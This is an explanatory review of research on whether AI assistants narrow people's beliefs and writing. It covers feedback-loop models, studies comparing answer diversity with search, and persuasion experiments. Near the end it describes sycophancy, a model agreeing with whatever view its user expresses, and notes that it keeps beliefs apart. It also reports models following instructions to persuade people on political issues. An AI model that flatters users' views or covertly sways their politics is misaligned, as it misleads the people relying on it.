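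If the assistant gives each user's belief a trust of λ₁ and each user gives the assistant's belief a trust of λ₂, each round trip of beliefs between the users and the assistant multiplies confidence by (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂. When this product is below 1, new evidence eventually corrects early errors and everyone converges on the truth. When it is above 1, confidence grows exponentially while evidence accumulates at a steady rate, so early errors become permanent. In Qiu and colleagues' simulations, beliefs converged on the truth when the product was 0.9 and on a false value when it was 1.1.

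With 100 users, trust only slightly above 0.1 in each direction is enough for lock-in. Even a billion users would not guarantee lock-in if the assistant averages their beliefs instead of adding up their confidence, because λ₁ then falls to 1/(*N* − 1) and the number of users cancels out. Lock-in then requires λ₂ above 1, which means that users trust the assistant's belief more than their own. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each source less as a group grows, and that fact-checking and the assistant's own sources of information could prevent lock-in.

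They also simulated the loop with 100 AI agents and an AI authority, all running on GPT-4.1 Nano. The agents began with opinions from a Reddit debating forum on four topics, such as whether population decline would benefit future generations. In each round, the authority read all the agents' opinions and announced a combined view, then the agents revised their own. On a scale from 0 to 1, opinions on every topic converged near 0.1 or 0.9.

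Simple averaging can't fully explain this. On one topic, opinions started evenly balanced around 0.5 and ended at about 0.9, while equal averaging would have kept the consensus around 0.5. The small language model probably also shifted opinions, perhaps by exaggerating whichever side was slightly ahead. The agents received no new evidence during the simulation, which made it easier for them to converge on an extreme.

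Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of the loop in 837,989 real conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Among concepts related to morality, politics or religion, users' messages to GPT-4 became less diverse over time, but messages to GPT-3.5 became more diverse. The trend turned downwards on all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six estimates suggested that new versions reduced diversity, but only two were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues describe this as early evidence. They measured what people typed, which may have changed for reasons other than their beliefs, such as learning new uses for a model.

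Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, ask when errors would keep growing instead of dying out. Despite the title, their model has no adoption threshold. It tracks the average distance between people's beliefs and the truth, *e*, and the AI's own error, *q*. People get a share μ of their information from AI and the rest from each other. Conversation multiplies errors by α, while checking and forgetting remove a share δ. Without any filtering of AI output, the average error in the next round is

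(1 − δ)[(1 − μ)α*e* + μ*q*]

Retraining then moves the AI's error part of the way towards people's average error. Errors die out if (1 − δ)[(1 − μ)α + μ] is below 1 and grow if it is above 1.

Bos and Bosi conclude that, at least in a society that would be stable without AI, regulators would need to filter AI output more strictly as people rely on it more. But the stability condition implies that such a society needs no filtering. The expression in the condition is a weighted average of (1 − δ)α and 1 − δ, which are both below 1 in that society, so the average is below 1 too. More AI use can even stabilise a society that amplifies errors. If conversation multiplies errors by 1.5 and people remove a fifth of them, errors grow without AI but die out once AI supplies more than half of people's information.

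This is because AI in this model passes errors on without amplifying them and adds no new ones after the start. If it instead has a constant error of its own, people's beliefs settle at a fixed distance from the truth. That distance is two-thirds of the AI's error when α is 1, δ is 0.2 and half of all information comes from AI. A persistent shared error seems a more realistic worry than one that grows without limit.

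### A strong broadcast that preserves variety

A uniform source doesn't always make a population more uniform. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's 1997 model of culture, each person has several features, such as language and taste in music, and each feature has several options. The probability that two neighbours interact equals the share of features they have in common, so neighbours with nothing in common never interact. When two neighbours do interact, one copies a feature from the other. If each feature has few enough options, the population usually ends up with a single culture.

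*Nonequilibrium transition induced by mass media in a model for social influence* (González-Avella, Cosenza and Tucci, 2005) models a broadcast that offers everyone the same set of features. People respond to it by the same rule as to a neighbour, so it doesn't affect anyone who shares none of its features. A weak broadcast led the population to adopt its culture, but a broadcast above a certain strength left the population divided into several cultures, even where people would have reached a single one without it.

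This happens because a strong broadcast converts people too quickly. If there are five features with ten options each, and everyone starts at random, about 59% of people share nothing with the broadcast. A weak broadcast gives these people time to copy features from varied neighbours. Some of those features match the broadcast, which can then influence them. When the broadcast is strong, their neighbours soon become exact copies of it, so the remaining people have nothing in common with either and keep their own cultures.

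Axelrod's rule fits a political broadcaster better than an assistant that explains how to fix a boiler, because people ask how to fix a boiler when they don't already know. The rule could apply to beliefs tied to a person's identity, if people who find an assistant's outlook alien stop consulting it and drift away from friends who still do. The assistant's users would then become more alike while the population stayed divided. In the pull formula, people who stop consulting the assistant have a β of 0, so it can influence them only through friends they still listen to.

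## How varied AI answers are compared with search results

Both explanations require an assistant to tell many people much the same thing. Researchers have measured how much generated answers vary, and in one case compared them with the web pages a search engine would have listed.

### Counting 70 million claims

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, asked 27 language models about 155 topics, from democracy and plastic waste to K-pop and the Falklands War. The models were versions of OpenAI's GPT, Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, released between late 2022 and August 2025. For each topic, every model received the same 200 prompts, which asked for information in different forms, such as an essay. Each model answered every prompt twice, once from what it had learned in training and once with passages from the top 20 Google results. This produced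 1.7 million answers.

Two answers can state the same fact in different words, so Wright and colleagues compared claims instead of wording. They had another language model split each answer into single claims, about 70 million in total and roughly 41 per answer. Their software put two claims in the same group only if each implied the other. "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and the same sentence with a "not" in it therefore count as two claims, even though they share almost every word. The researchers then applied the effective-number formula to the groups to get each model's score, which is its effective number of claims about a topic.

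An AI judge, whose ratings mostly matched those of human annotators, found that about 14% of the ungrouped claims it checked belonged in a group. Counting one claim as two raises the score, so all the scores, including the one for search, are probably somewhat too high.

Samples of equal size would also be unfair to the more varied source. Suppose one model makes only 500 different claims about democracy and another makes 50,000. A sample of 5,000 claims captures nearly everything in the first model's range but at most a tenth of the second's, so the second model looks less varied than it is. Ecologists have the same problem when they count species, and Wright and colleagues borrowed their solution. They estimated each sample's coverage, meaning the share of a source's output that consists of claims already in the sample. For a large sample, this is close to

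coverage ≈ 1 − *f*₁/*n*

where *n* is the number of claims in the sample and *f*₁ is the number that appear only once. If 200 of 1,000 claims appear once, the next claim has about a 20% chance of being new, so coverage is about 80%. The researchers then discarded claims from the better-covered samples until their coverage matched that of the worst-covered model.

For comparison, Wright and colleagues took claims from up to 40 Google results per topic. They ran the searches on 1 January 2026, using only the topic's name, such as "democracy", as the query. The search samples often had lower coverage than those from any model, and the researchers did not adjust for this, so search is probably more varied than its score suggests.

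### GPT-5 came close to search

Every model scored lower than search. Search averaged 3,110, and GPT-5, the most varied model, averaged 2,621. Search was therefore 18.7% more diverse than GPT-5, but GPT-5 was only about 16% less diverse than search, because the second percentage is measured against search's higher score. The University of Copenhagen confused the two percentages when it announced that GPT-5 gives at least 18.7% less varied information than Google.

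Most of the models were much further behind. Wright and colleagues estimate that a typical model scores about 940 without retrieval and about 1,600 with it, or 30% and 51% of the score for search. Retrieval helped in this test, but the researchers deliberately shuffled the relevant passages so that different prompts came with different ones. A commercial assistant that bases everyone's answer on the same few best-matching passages might gain less from retrieval.

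In every family except Qwen, newer models also mostly gave more varied answers than older ones of similar size. GPT-5's diversity score was more than five times that of GPT-4o, from a year earlier, and a further gain a fraction of that size would put an assistant ahead of search. Wright and colleagues tested nothing newer than GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, and no Claude or Gemini models, so their finding that every model trails search may already be out of date.

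Scores fell as models got larger, with small models about 219 points above medium-sized ones and large models about 186 below. Wright and colleagues suspect that larger models memorise more of their training text, which narrows what they write about a topic. Another possibility is that smaller models score higher because they make more mistakes, since the score counts false claims the same as true ones. Errors on web pages could also account for some of search's lead.

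Wright and colleagues also matched the models' claims about topics from eight countries to Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The claims reflected the English articles significantly more for five countries and the local ones significantly more for none. All the prompts were in English, so someone who asks in Korean or Portuguese might get a different mix.

Retrieval added the most variety for topics from countries such as the United States, India and France, and the gain was larger where the search results were more varied. The researchers ran their searches from the United States, which probably left out much of what people write about other countries' history and politics.

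### Varied details around the same main points

Answers can score in the thousands even when every user reads some of the same claims. Suppose every answer about rents contains 40 claims. Ten are the same in all the answers, and the other 30 are drawn at random from a pool of 3,000. The effective number of claims is then about 1,265, which is more than a typical model scored without retrieval. If "investors are driving up rents" is among the ten, every user gets that explanation from the assistant, however much the other claims vary.

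Wright and colleagues found some sign of this pattern. They list the most frequent claims for four topics. These were broad, familiar facts, and the fifth most common claim appeared only about half as often as the first. Web pages about a topic may well share a core of familiar facts too.

Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, looked only at the main subject of each answer. They asked ten models to name or write about a well-known person from one of six groups, including physicists, poets and women philosophers. Each model answered 36 prompts, such as "Write a short poem about a well-known chemist", 100 times each. When asked for a short article about a physicist, Llama 4 chose Stephen Hawking all 100 times.

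In ten answers to the same prompt, the models named between 1.9 and 4 different people on average. Newer models were usually less varied:

| Developer | Older model | Names in ten answers | Newer model | Names in ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 2.5 | GPT-5.2 | 2.2 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | 1.9 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 | 3.5 | Llama 4 Scout | 2.0 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 2.5 | 4.0 | Qwen 3 | 2.8 |
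| Mistral | Mistral 7B | 2.9 | Ministral 3 | 3.2 |

The difference for OpenAI is small enough to be due to chance, and some of the pairs differ in size as well as age. Still, the table shows no sign of the rise that Wright and colleagues measured. Both results could be right if newer models add more varied details to a more predictable main point. The main point probably matters more for beliefs, because people are most likely to remember and repeat it.

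Together, the ten models named only 2% to 24% of the people on Wikipedia's list for each profession. These percentages depend heavily on the length of the list. The models named 121 composers and 125 computer scientists, which were 2% of the listed composers and 18% of the listed computer scientists, because the list of composers is seven times as long. Kirsten and colleagues also compared the models with reference lists rather than with people, many of whom would probably name Einstein if asked for a physicist.

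Mathematical proofs are closer to explanations. Kirsten and colleagues gave the models nine problems with several known solutions, ten times each. When asked to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, the models repeatedly gave Euclid's proof, although mathematicians have published at least 200 proofs. Euclid's proof is correct and easy to follow, so these narrow answers leave nobody with a false belief, but they don't help a student who wants to learn different methods.

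Choosing words more randomly made little difference. When the researchers raised the randomness for Gemini 3, a text about a chemist was worded differently but was still about Antoine Lavoisier. Asking for alternatives worked much better. When a user kept asking "Can you suggest a different person?", the models named 8.2 valid people in ten answers on average, compared with 2.9 when they answered the original prompt ten times. The models can evidently produce less common answers, but users have to know that other answers exist before they can ask for them.

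### How many search results people read

Wright and colleagues' score for search describes what people would see if together they read all 40 pages, but few people read that much. SparkToro, a marketing firm, reported in *Less than One Third of Google Searches Still Send a Click* (2026) that 68% of American Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a click, up from 60% in 2024. The two figures come from different panels of users, so the size of the rise is uncertain. The other 32% of searches in 2026 include those that led to clicks on advertisements or Google's own services, so fewer than a third led to a page outside Google. SparkToro left out searches in Google's mobile app, where it thinks even fewer people click.

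AI Overviews account for some of the missing clicks. The Decoder describes a Pew Research Center analysis of nearly 69,000 searches by 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked on a standard result in 8% of searches with an Overview and 15% of those without one. They clicked on a source inside the Overview only 1% of the time. This comparison could exaggerate the effect of Overviews, because Google may show them mostly for simple questions that need little reading.

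According to a ProMarket article on a field experiment by Agarwal (2026), more than 1,000 people installed a browser extension that removed Google's AI Overviews for a randomly chosen group, and the researchers followed them for two weeks. Where an Overview appeared, it reduced clicks on ordinary results by 39.8% and raised the number of searches without any click by 34.5%. It didn't change how often people searched. So for many questions, the realistic alternative to an assistant's answer is a few lines written by Google's own model, perhaps with a glance at the titles below.

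These figures show whether people click, but not how they spread their clicks over the results. Older data give an idea. In a sample of seven million queries to the search engine AltaVista from 2001, Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues (2006), in *Topical interests and the mitigation of search engine bias*, found that the chance of a click fell with a result's rank *r* roughly as

1/*r*¹·⁶

On that pattern, the first of 40 results gets about 48% of the clicks and the top three get 71%, so the effective number of pages is about 8. Eight pages contain fewer different claims than 40, but more than a fifth as many, because pages on one topic repeat each other. Since GPT-5 was only 16% behind search, weighting the pages by clicks could put GPT-5 level or ahead.

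Real searches also return more varied results than the searches in the study. Wright and colleagues typed in one query per topic, but people who want to know about democracy type thousands of different queries and see different lists of results. A fairer comparison would use real queries and prompts, and weight each page or answer by how many people read it. Until someone does that, the evidence that assistants expose a population to less variety than search is weaker than it appears from the headline numbers.

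### The earlier fear about search engines

About twenty years ago, researchers worried that search engines, too, would concentrate attention, creating a "googlearchy" in which a few established sites would take nearly all the traffic. Google ranked pages partly by how many other pages linked to them. People clicked on the top results and linked to them from their own sites, which pushed those pages even higher.

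Fortunato and colleagues turned this fear into a numerical prediction. If people only follow links from page to page, a page with ten times as many links gets about ten times as many visits. With a search engine, two effects combine. Links improve a page's average rank, with an exponent of about 1.1, and a better rank attracts more clicks, with the exponent of 1.6 from the AltaVista data. If *k* is the number of links to a page, its traffic should grow as

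*k*¹·¹ ˣ ¹·⁶ ≈ *k*¹·⁸

A page with ten times as many links would then get about 60 times the traffic.

The researchers checked this against 28,164 websites, using traffic estimates from a browser toolbar. Over much of the range, traffic grew as about *k*⁰·⁸, where *k* is the number of links to a site, so ten times as many links brought only about six times as many visits. Attention was less concentrated than it would have been without search engines.

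Fortunato and colleagues attribute this to the variety of people's queries. The original prediction treats every search as if it ranked the whole web, but most queries match only a small part of it. A local history site with few links can come first for a question about rent strikes in one town, because few other pages mention them. When they added the measured number of matches per query to their model, it closely reproduced the observed traffic. They acknowledge other possible explanations, such as people preferring to link to pages that search engines don't already rank highly.

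Attention can still concentrate on some of the pages that match a query. *Opinion Dynamics via Search Engines (and other Algorithmic Gatekeepers)* (2018) models a search engine that ranks sites by past clicks and users who pay extra attention to the top results. If that extra attention is strong enough, a site that starts slightly ahead keeps increasing its lead over another site with the same information. Specific queries spread attention across subjects, but they may not add much variety to the explanations people find on one subject.

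It is unclear whether asking varied questions protects assistant users from narrowing. A specific search query often leads to a different page by a different writer, whereas a specific prompt goes to the same model as everyone else's. A tenant who mentions that her landlord has just sold the building might get an answer about her legal rights, or the usual explanation of rents with a sentence about new owners. Retrieval could help by finding the same obscure pages that a search would. Wright and colleagues varied the form of their prompts but hardly varied how specific they were, so their results don't show whether more specific questions get more varied answers.

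### Do rival assistants count as one source?

Even if one assistant gives narrow answers, a population could still hold varied beliefs as long as rival assistants give different answers, as the four towns did with one newspaper each.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that rival models are much alike. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests based on what real users had asked, such as a request for a self-help page's motto. Their main results cover 25 models. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and compared the answers on a scale where 1 is the closest match.

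Answers by the same model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers by different models to the same request were almost as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. Two versions of Qwen wrote the same motto word for word.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison makes the models look more alike than they are, because any two sensible answers to one question share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues measured the similarity between pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief. The median was 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the lower averages between rival models.

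The models repeat ideas, but less than the original comparison implied. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-request pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. Similarity scores are also a poor guide to whether models agree about facts. When Wright and colleagues tried the method with a different embedding model, the two contradictory sentences about Claude Shannon scored 0.94.

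Counting ideas directly avoids this problem. Jiang and colleagues reported that answers to a request for a metaphor about time formed two main clusters, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues used a language model to label 2,150 of that study's answers, from 43 models, and found that about 90% compared time to a river and 3% to weaving. In their sample of 15 newer models, 80% of the answers included a river. On this request, at least, the models come close to being a single source.

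People have compared time to a river for thousands of years, though, and neither study shows how often people today would make that comparison if asked. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out in a small online pilot with paid participants, but dropped the results because they suspected that AI had written most of the answers. They also found that time was one of the least varied of the 12 subjects they tested.

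Other measurements suggest that rival models' answers are more varied than a single source's would be, but less varied than those of many separate sources. For each request, Jiang and colleagues picked the 50 answers out of 1,250 that were most similar to each other. On average, these came from about eight models. All 50 would come from one model if each model had its own distinct style and ideas, while Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that they would come from about 22 if the models were interchangeable.

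The lists of names in Kirsten and colleagues' study show a similar pattern. With ten answers to each of the 36 prompts, the average model named 54 different people. If no two models had named the same person, the ten models would have named 538 people in total. They named 227, about as many as four models with no names in common. This comparison probably overstates how much the models differ, because the pool contains ten times as many answers as one model gave, and even ten copies of one model would have named some extra people.

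The most common answer also differed between companies' models. To prove Fermat's little theorem, Google's models consistently used induction, which builds from each number to the next, while OpenAI's tended to derive it from a more general theorem of Euler's. Students who use different assistants would therefore learn different proofs, even though each assistant nearly always repeats its own. Competition between assistants can preserve some variety in a population without giving any individual user more of it.

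The tenant who checks one assistant against another learns more if the two make different mistakes. Suppose each is wrong about 20% of claims that are either true or false. If their errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so when they agree, they are right about 94% of the time. If the second assistant repeats half of the first one's mistakes, both are right 70% of the time and both are wrong 10% of the time, so when they agree, they are right about 88% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, they are right 80% of the time when they agree, the same as one assistant alone.

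Jiang and colleagues' results can't show which case is closest to the truth, because their requests had no single right answer. Companies train their models on much of the same text, so the models are likely to share some errors. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models may also resemble each other because developers use shared data or text that other models wrote, but they didn't test this. Two assistants that both blame investors are therefore probably stronger evidence than one, but weaker evidence than two people who have each studied the question.

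## What happens to people's beliefs and writing when they use AI assistants

Two people can read the same answer from an assistant and come away with different beliefs, or share a belief and describe it differently. A tenant might paste an assistant's paragraph about investors into a letter to her council without believing it, which makes writing in the city more alike. Her neighbour might accept the explanation and put it in her own words, which makes people's beliefs more alike. Researchers have much more data on writing because it is easy to collect in bulk.

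### More uniform writing

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) analysed more than 880,000 texts, mostly stories from Reddit (318,490), community news articles from Patch (379,583) and computer science abstracts (80,238). The researchers scored the complexity of each text's writing, calculated how much the scores varied within each month from 2018, and looked for a change after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

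The variance declined in all three collections after the release. In the abstracts, it was already falling and then fell almost three times as fast. On Reddit, it declined gradually, with no immediate drop. At Patch, it dropped at once, and the later decline was barely significant (p = 0.049). The sudden drop is hard to attribute to ChatGPT, because few local reporters could have adopted it within weeks. A change in what Patch published might have had the same effect.

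Sourati and colleagues also tested whether a rise in AI-written text predicted a later fall in variance. It did for the abstracts and Reddit, but not for Patch. The Reddit result is weak evidence because it depends on a delay of up to 20 months, and the data cover only 24 months after ChatGPT's release.

In a controlled test with a clearer result, researchers had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polish 1,000 Reddit posts and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. Across all the datasets and models in the study, rewriting cut the variance in complexity by 21% to 50%, or the standard deviation by 11% to 29%. Only the text changed in this test, but in the averaging model, one consultation would reduce the spread of beliefs by the same proportion if people gave the answer a weight of 0.11 to 0.29.

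The rewritten texts seemed to keep their meaning. On a similarity scale where 1 is the closest match, 87% of them scored above 0.95 against their originals. Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2026) says that writing styles became more similar without a change in overall meaning. This evidence about meaning comes from the rewriting test, in which the models polished finished texts, so it doesn't show what happens when people ask a model what to write. Similarity scores can also miss a change of meaning, as they did for the two contradictory sentences about Claude Shannon.

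Heavier use of AI assistants may change what people write as well as how they write it. The blog post *AI is changing the style and substance of human writing, study finds* quotes an NBC News report on research by Google and several universities. In that research, people who relied heavily on language models gave answers that differed significantly in meaning from those of people who used them partly or not at all. This doesn't show that the heavy users agreed with each other, because their answers could have changed in different ways.

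The best-known early evidence on creative writing is a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, in which about 300 people wrote very short stories, some using ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative on average, but those stories were also more similar to each other than the stories written without them.

Assistants may also influence speech. Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) describes a Max Planck Institute analysis of 740,249 hours of content, which found that words ChatGPT tends to use, such as "delve" and "meticulous", are becoming more common in everyday conversation. Since people can't paste text into a conversation, they seem to have absorbed some of the vocabulary, though they can do so without changing their opinions.

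More uniform writing also makes beliefs harder to study. Sourati and colleagues found that polishing a text with AI weakens clues to its author's personality and political leanings. A researcher who infers beliefs from online posts could therefore mistake a change in how people write for a narrowing of what they believe.

### Advice based on AI summaries

The advice people give reflects their beliefs more closely than their writing style does, and it is also what a friend would hear. In *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun compared advice that people wrote after using a language model with advice written after a web search. They ran seven experiments with 10,462 participants in total.

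In the first experiment, 1,104 people used either ChatGPT or Google to research how to plant a vegetable garden, then wrote advice for an imagined friend. *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that participants who learned from web pages wrote longer advice, and their texts were less alike. Those who used AI summaries spent less time learning, put less thought into their advice and felt less ownership of it.

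People who search Google may open different pages, so their advice could vary simply because they read different facts. The second experiment removed this difference by giving all 1,979 participants the same information, either as a set of linked websites or as a summary in the style of ChatGPT. Melumad (2025), in *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*, reports that the effect remained, and that it also appeared when people used Google's AI Overview instead of ordinary links.

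When people read several pages, they have to decide what matters and how the pieces fit together, and they do so in different ways. A summary gives everyone the same selection and arrangement, so what people say could become more alike even if assistants and search engines supplied the same facts. Neither threshold models nor averaging models include this effect.

Adding links to the summary may not help much. In an experiment with about 800 people who used a version of ChatGPT that provided web links, only about one in four clicked on any, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow*.

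Melumad and Yun also had 1,501 other people rate the advice without knowing where it came from, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025). The raters found the advice based on AI less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

In the hypothetical city, a friend who repeated the assistant's explanation was as convincing as any other friend. But the same summaries that make users more alike may also make them worse at spreading what they learned. If second-hand AI advice is less convincing, a cascade needs more seeds, as it does when adopters tell fewer of their friends.

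The advice may make people's knowledge look more alike than it was. Participants received the same payment however good their advice was, and someone who wrote two sentences about soil may have known more. People who write less probably leave out the less common points first, so their texts would look more similar even if they had learned different things.

### A smaller study that found no difference

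Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, found no such disadvantage for assistants. They randomly assigned 194 people to research a debated topic, such as whether schools should require uniforms, with either a search engine or an assistant running on GPT-5 mini. Participants listed arguments on both sides before and after the task.

Assistant users listed 2.77 new arguments on average, and search users listed 2.58. The samples were small, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 fewer arguments to 0.8 more for assistant users. Critical reasoning scores were also nearly the same, at 2.82 for assistant users and 2.85 for search users out of 4. Assistant users spent about eight minutes on the task and search users about five and a half, whereas in Melumad and Yun's work the AI users were faster.

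Attitudes changed about equally in both groups, and roughly two-thirds of the people in each group kept the same attitude. Among the 98 people who used the assistant, 16 came to hold their view more strongly, while 17 weakened or reversed theirs. These results don't suggest that the assistant drew people towards the middle, though a study this small would detect only a large effect.

The topics were familiar, so many participants may have had little left to learn, and most participants lived in South Africa. A more basic limitation is that the study counted each person's new arguments but didn't check whether different people had learned the same ones. The average would be three whether everybody learned the same three arguments or each person learned a different three. Melumad and Yun compared people with each other, so their experiments are more informative about narrowing, even though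 they measured advice instead of beliefs.

### Slanted questions can keep beliefs apart

An assistant is less of a shared source if people who disagree ask it different questions. In 21 experiments with 9,906 participants, Leung and Urminsky (2025, *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*) found that people often phrase a search so that it presumes what they already believe, and then read results that agree with them.

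People's search terms can lean towards what they already believe, though most people don't seem to do this on purpose. In one experiment, 713 people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about and wrote a search term for it. The healthier they thought it was, the more their search term leaned towards benefits (a correlation of 0.34). Only 8% said they had wanted to confirm their belief.

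Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned participants slanted search queries to test how the queries affected their beliefs. For example, some participants searched Google for "nuclear energy is good" and others for "nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, the two groups' beliefs differed in the direction of their queries on all six topics, by between 0.29 standard deviations (for future crime rates) and 1.39 (for nuclear energy).

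The researchers then showed 774 people ChatGPT's answers to similar pairs of opposite prompts. The answers acknowledged the other side, but the groups still ended up about half a standard deviation apart on crime, petrol prices and nuclear energy. The gap was smaller than with Google for nuclear energy, larger for crime and about the same for petrol prices. Leung and Urminsky used GPT-3.5, which is several generations old, and participants couldn't ask follow-up questions, so current assistants may behave differently.

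These differences can affect what people do. In a Google experiment with 346 students, 52% of those who had searched for the benefits of caffeine chose a caffeinated drink to take home, compared with 36% of those who had searched for the risks.

Random assignment shows that slanted queries can drive people's beliefs apart, but it exaggerates how much this happens in everyday use. When people wrote their own queries on the six topics, only 9% to 34% were slanted, depending on the topic. Another experiment measured 751 people's beliefs about caffeine before and after a Google search. A one-point difference between two people before the search predicted a 0.64-point difference afterwards, and the slant of their queries accounted for only about 0.045 points of it.

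When everyone in that experiment had to use the same balanced query, a one-point difference in belief shrank to 0.55 points. In the averaging model, this is a 45% pull towards a common position, compared with 36% when people wrote their own queries. Some of the pull in both cases is probably measurement noise, because people don't rate the same belief identically twice. The comparison still suggests that a source brings people closer together when it answers everyone in the same way.

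Leung and Urminsky recommend broader answers, which they think would help people share a common set of facts. They tested this with 793 people who asked an assistant how age affects thinking. One version gave the most relevant answer to each person's question, and the other gave a balanced view with several perspectives. People who received the balanced version were about 0.4 standard deviations more positive about older people's abilities and found the answers just as useful.

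Broader answers would thus show each user a wider range of views, but they could make beliefs across the population more alike. If everyone gets both sides however they phrase the question, people who phrase it differently no longer see different evidence, and everyone moves towards the same balanced view. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the view its user has expressed, instead helps to keep people's beliefs different.

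### Persuasion and where it leads

The largest experiments on how assistants change beliefs test deliberate persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*), 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked with one of 19 language models. The researchers told each model to argue for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues, and they balanced left-wing and right-wing positions. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

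Agreement rose an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group, and 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. One month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

A large persuasive effect doesn't necessarily make people's beliefs more alike. If everyone moved up by exactly 9.4 points, the average would change but the differences between people would stay the same. Beliefs become more alike only if people who start far apart move closer together.

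Suppose half of a city opposes rent control and rates it 25 out of 100, while the other half supports it and rates it 75. If opponents move by 15.2 points when they hear the case for it, and the overall average is 9.4, supporters must move by 3.6. Assuming that arguments against rent control work equally well, one conversation per person would have these effects:

| What the assistant argues | Opponents' rating | Supporters' rating | Standard deviation |
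|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 25 | 75 | 25.0 |
| The case for rent control, to everyone | 40.2 | 78.6 | 19.2 |
| Either side, at random | 40.2 or 21.4 | 78.6 or 59.8 | 21.4 |
| Whichever side the user already takes | 21.4 | 78.6 | 28.6 |

Beliefs narrow most when the assistant pushes everyone the same way. Random arguments narrow them slightly, because people move further when they hear the side they disagree with. More random arguments would keep people moving back and forth instead of bringing them to one view. An assistant that backs each user's side drives people apart. In all four rows, a survey asking only whether people were for or against rent control would still find two equal camps. If only 40% of the effect lasted for a month, the standard deviation in the second row would recover to 22.7.

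In the experiments, the researchers chose which side the models argued. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI followed instructions to argue for more welcoming views on immigration with some participants and against the minimum wage with others. An ordinary assistant has no assigned side, although its answers may still lean one way.

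Any such lean could affect many people at once. In *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) point out that most users rely on a few assistants, so an update to one model could shift a large population's beliefs in one direction. Their argument is conceptual and has no data behind it, but one of Hackenburg and colleagues' results is consistent with it. Tailoring arguments to the individual added only 0.43 points to the persuasive effect, so one set of arguments can work almost as well for everybody as tailored ones.

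An assistant can also make people more alike by moving them in opposite directions towards the same position. John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times has argued that assistants draw users away from extreme positions. If so, someone at 25 and someone at 75 might both move towards 50. Averaging models predict this when the shared answer is moderate. Experiments that measure only the average change in agreement can't fully show whether beliefs narrow, because that depends on where people end up.

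### When agreement is a gain

Narrowing is a gain when it means more people hold a true belief. The effective number of beliefs doesn't depend on whether those beliefs are true, so researchers also have to check accuracy.

*Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could make people's beliefs more accurate, with 1,265 participants around the 2024 American presidential election. Participants rated objectively true or false political statements on a five-point scale, read some responses and could then revise their ratings. Some read responses from three other people, while the rest read responses from two people and one from GPT-4o mini, which tailored its message to each participant's likely news sources and style of argument.

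Participants who saw the model's message moved towards the truth by 0.35 points, compared with 0.10 for those who saw only other people's responses. The researchers had told the model which statements were true, so the experiment shows what an accurate source can do, but not how often assistants are accurate. The model's message also replaced one person's response, so participants who saw it might have moved further partly because they read one fewer mistaken response.

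Participants then chose three sources to follow in later rounds, and 70% of those who could follow the model did so at least once. Proma and colleagues report that these participants followed people with more accurate beliefs. On a scale from 0 (fully accurate) to 4 (least accurate), the people they followed averaged 1.55, compared with 2.02 for the people followed in the group without the model.

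How the researchers calculated this score could explain much of the gap. They left out the most accurate source each person followed. For someone who followed the model, that was the model, so both people they followed counted. For someone in the other group, it was the most accurate of the three people they followed, so only the two less accurate ones counted. If ratings were spread evenly over the scale and people chose whom to follow at random, this rule alone would make the second group's choices look 0.6 points worse.

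If the effect on whom people follow is real, it connects the two explanations of narrowing. Someone who accepts an assistant's answer and then seeks out people who agree with it gains several human sources for the same belief. A shared source would then help build networks in which beliefs spread easily by threshold contagion.

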